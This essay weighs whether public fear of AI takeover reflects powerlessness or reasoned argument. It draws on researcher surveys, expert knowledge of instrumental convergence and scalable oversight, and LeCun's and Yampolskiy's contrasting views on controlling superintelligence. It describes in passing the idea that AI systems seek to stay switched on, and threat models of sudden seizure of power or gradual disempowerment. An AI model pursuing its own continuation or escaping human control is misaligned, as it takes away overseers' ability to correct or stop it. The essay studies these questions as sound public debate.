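If executives gain from calming people, their reassurances are almost worthless as evidence about the dangers of AI, but their warnings are strong evidence. If they also gain from frightening people, as Ball and Lennard suspect, their warnings are almost worthless too. Either way, an executive's warning is no reason to think AI is less likely to be dangerous.

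It isn't clear which row applies to the warnings of 2026. Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the alarm, which suggests that the warnings cost the companies money, at least at first. But executives might accept a temporary loss in return for regulations that keep out smaller competitors.

Swoboda and colleagues question whether talk of existential risk attracts investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and warnings of extinction became common at about the same time. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They also note that academics, politicians and others with no AI company to promote signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside executives.

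Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that headlines about catastrophe didn't make readers less concerned about immediate harms, which counts against the charge of distraction. Even if extinction did crowd other issues out of the news, that would be a reason to talk about it less, but it wouldn't show whether the danger was real. One member of Swoboda's team works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so readers should judge these replies by the evidence rather than assume the team is neutral.

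The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip*, an essay by the management scholar Benjamin Dow, suggests a sensible limit for this kind of suspicion. It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies hide information and serve themselves, but the suspicion becomes a problem when someone accepts no explanation except a secret plot and takes any contrary evidence as further proof of it. Dow gives examples from both sides. Some people believe that companies are building AI to destroy jobs and make everyone dependent on government payments. Donald Trump called efforts to restrict AI and data centers a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, and so avoided discussing the risks.

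### Researchers who fear what they build

AI researchers are hard for the sociological account to explain. They understand the technology better than the public does and have more influence over it, so if fear of a takeover came mainly from ignorance and powerlessness, they should feel very little of it.

A large 2023 survey of AI researchers included the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard event. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean was 16.2%, because some gave much higher answers. The median at Harvard was around 50%, though that audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and answered more than two years later.

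The account can explain why researchers gave lower answers than the audience, but it explains less well why their answers weren't close to zero. According to Field, roughly 40% of the researchers in that survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

A defender of this account could reply that AI researchers feel powerless too. In Pew's survey, almost half of AI experts said they had little or no control over AI in their own lives, and a researcher who quits in protest can't stop a rival company. This may well be true, but it makes the account harder to test. If we call everyone who fears AI powerless, no evidence could count against it. Testing it would require measuring how much control experts feel they have over the direction of AI, and whether those who feel less are more afraid.

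Field instead surveyed 111 experts on how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew more about it were slightly less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Only 15% of experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

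These results are the opposite of what we would expect if fear came from ignorance. But they don't prove that learning about AI safety makes people worried, because worried people have more reason to read about it. Their knowledge of the subject is poor evidence that their worries are correct, just as a priest's ability to explain transubstantiation is poor evidence that the doctrine is true. The experts who worried most also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about 10% of those Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program.

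Field also gave each expert one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The idea that people simply respond to arguments explains this result no better than the sociological account does. Perhaps the experts had already made up their minds, or a few minutes of reading was too little to change them.

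*Why They Disagree* uses language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for those about human relationships.

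The two sides seldom disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree on what AI can do today and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop defenses along the way, such as personal assistants that block manipulative messages the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to keeping the most complex program ever written free of bugs for a century or more, and thinks a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

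People don't always say why they really believe something, and the study contains no claims about speakers' motives. LeCun may be calm because he has a successful career, and Yampolskiy may be gloomy by temperament. But researchers don't need to know how either man feels to investigate how quickly AI improves and whether people can recover from its failures.

### If people are right to feel powerless

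Many people really do have very little influence over AI companies. They can't vote on what a company builds or inspect its models, and they often can't tell when someone is using AI on them. A feeling of lost control that comes from noticing this is a response to facts, unlike the mood described in the debunking argument so far, which has nothing to do with them.

In Pew's surveys, people had more confidence in the government's regulation of AI when their own party was in power. Even this pattern may partly reflect an accurate judgment, though it looks like bias, because voters usually have less influence over a government run by the other party.

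People can be right that they have little say over AI companies and still misjudge how dangerous the machines are. Bus passengers may have no say in how the driver drives, but that doesn't tell them whether the brakes work. Their lack of influence matters more if the driver is racing another bus, because he may then take risks they would have refused. If the companies are moving faster than most people want, as September's polls suggest, the public's powerlessness makes an accident more likely, and people who feel it are responding to something relevant to the risk.

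The feeling of losing control is better evidence for some AI takeover warnings than for others. If the fear is of a slow decline in which institutions stop serving people, losing influence over companies and governments is part of the danger, so someone who notices that loss has noticed an early symptom. The same loss is only weak evidence that a machine will suddenly seize power, since a company could be fully accountable to voters and still misunderstand what it had built.

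Suppose a law gave the public a real say, for example by letting an elected body halt the training of a new model. If fewer people then feared a takeover, some of the change would be reasonable, because a company is less dangerous when the public can stop it. The change wouldn't by itself show, as a skeptic might conclude, that their fear had been about power all along.
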